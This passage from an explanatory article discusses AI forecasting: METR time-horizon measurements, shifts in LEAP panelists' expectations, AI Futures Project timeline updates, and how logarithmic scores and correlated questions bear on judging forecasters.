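The experts' answer for the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's trend since 2019 and is slower than its trends since 2023 and 2024. Even at that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027. The median expert's date for that is 2030, which implies that progress will slow or that many experts didn't use the trend. Superforecasters were closer to the trend, although they had been less accurate than experts on the tests in the 2022 tournament.

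In November 2026, METR published new measurements on a larger set of tasks, many of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's main chart uses a 50% success rate, so the figure isn't directly comparable with LEAP's forecasts, which use 80%. In the spring, the best 80% horizon was about an eighth of the 12 hours that Cotra gave for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour week at 50% would correspond to about 5 hours at 80%, well above all three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year.

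The new figure of a working week can be compared more directly with Cotra's own forecast from January. Her middle estimate for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, which is about a working week. However, METR has changed its tasks since then, which could account for some of the difference.

The same update also contained evidence for people who expect slower change. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. So a forecaster who underestimated the time horizons can still reasonably say that AI progresses fastest where a computer can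 check the answer.

### How forecasts changed between LEAP's first and eighth waves

LEAP asked its panelists in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI will have affected the world by 2040 on Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, which gives an expected level.

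| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times, so changes in membership can't explain the shift. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between them from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The superforecasters' most common top choice changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century by 2026.

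On average, the group that had expected less changed its answer more, which looks as if both groups were learning from the same events. But individual answers moved in both directions. About 74% of participants ended within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. The institute considers the question too subjective to resolve, so nobody can say which group is now closer to the truth.

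The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. The institute's surveys on risks and benefits, which ran until early July, didn't repeat the question, so the effect of the autumn's events on the panel's views is unknown.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have shifted their views further. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

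In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update's authors all now expect one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their scenario has done well on this measure so far, but the measure is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The new dates are also forecasts and could prove wrong.

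### What one surprise can teach

If LEAP's question for 2027 resolves "Yes", the experts who gave that outcome a low probability will get very poor scores. The table shows the logarithmic score for each probability, where lower is better.

| Forecast for 2027 | Score if "Yes" | Score if "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (lower quartile) | 3.51 | 0.03 |
| 10% (median) | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 20% (upper quartile) | 1.61 | 0.22 |
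| 44.5% (top tenth) | 0.81 | 0.59 |

If one expert gives an event a 3% chance and another gives it 20%, the second considers a "Yes" 6.7 times as probable as the first does, while the first considers a "No" only 1.2 times as probable as the second does. About ten independent questions like this would have to resolve "No" to offset a single "Yes" in the first expert's record against the second.

That is a strong result from one question, but it doesn't show that an expert who said 10% reasoned badly. Judging that would take many of the expert's forecasts on different subjects.

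Questions about AI are mostly about the same thing. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress will be fast. If it is, each of four difficult tests has a 90% chance of falling within two years. If it isn't, each has a 5% chance. Nora gives each test

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

AI then passes all four. Someone who treats them as independent will put the probability of this at 0.22⁴, or about one in 430, and conclude that Nora is a terrible forecaster. Under her own assumptions, the probability was 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 13%. Her four misses came from a single error about how fast progress would be. After seeing the results, she should be almost certain that progress is fast. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about AI than about Nora's skill.

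This outcome also counts against some reasons for low forecasts more than others. Many LEAP experts who doubted that AI could help with a Millennium problem said that current language models could not do such creative work, or that it would take "entirely new architectures". Two solutions in three months are strong evidence against that reasoning, unless the systems turn out to work very differently from their predecessors. Experts who based their forecasts on how rarely people had solved these problems need to change their reference class.

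Someone like Hugo, who thinks that AI's economic effects depend on how fast companies reorganise, has much less to revise. Many LEAP experts had given high forecasts because mathematics has clear rules and checkable answers. Most office work doesn't, so success in mathematics could come long before AI can replace an office worker.

### From short-run accuracy to long-run beliefs

A good record of predicting AI test scores a year ahead is evidence that a forecaster understands current AI, but long-run forecasts also depend on questions those tests don't cover. In the AI Digest survey, people predicted test scores much more accurately than revenue or public concern.

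The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, but even those results may provide little evidence for either side unless something remarkable happens. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09.
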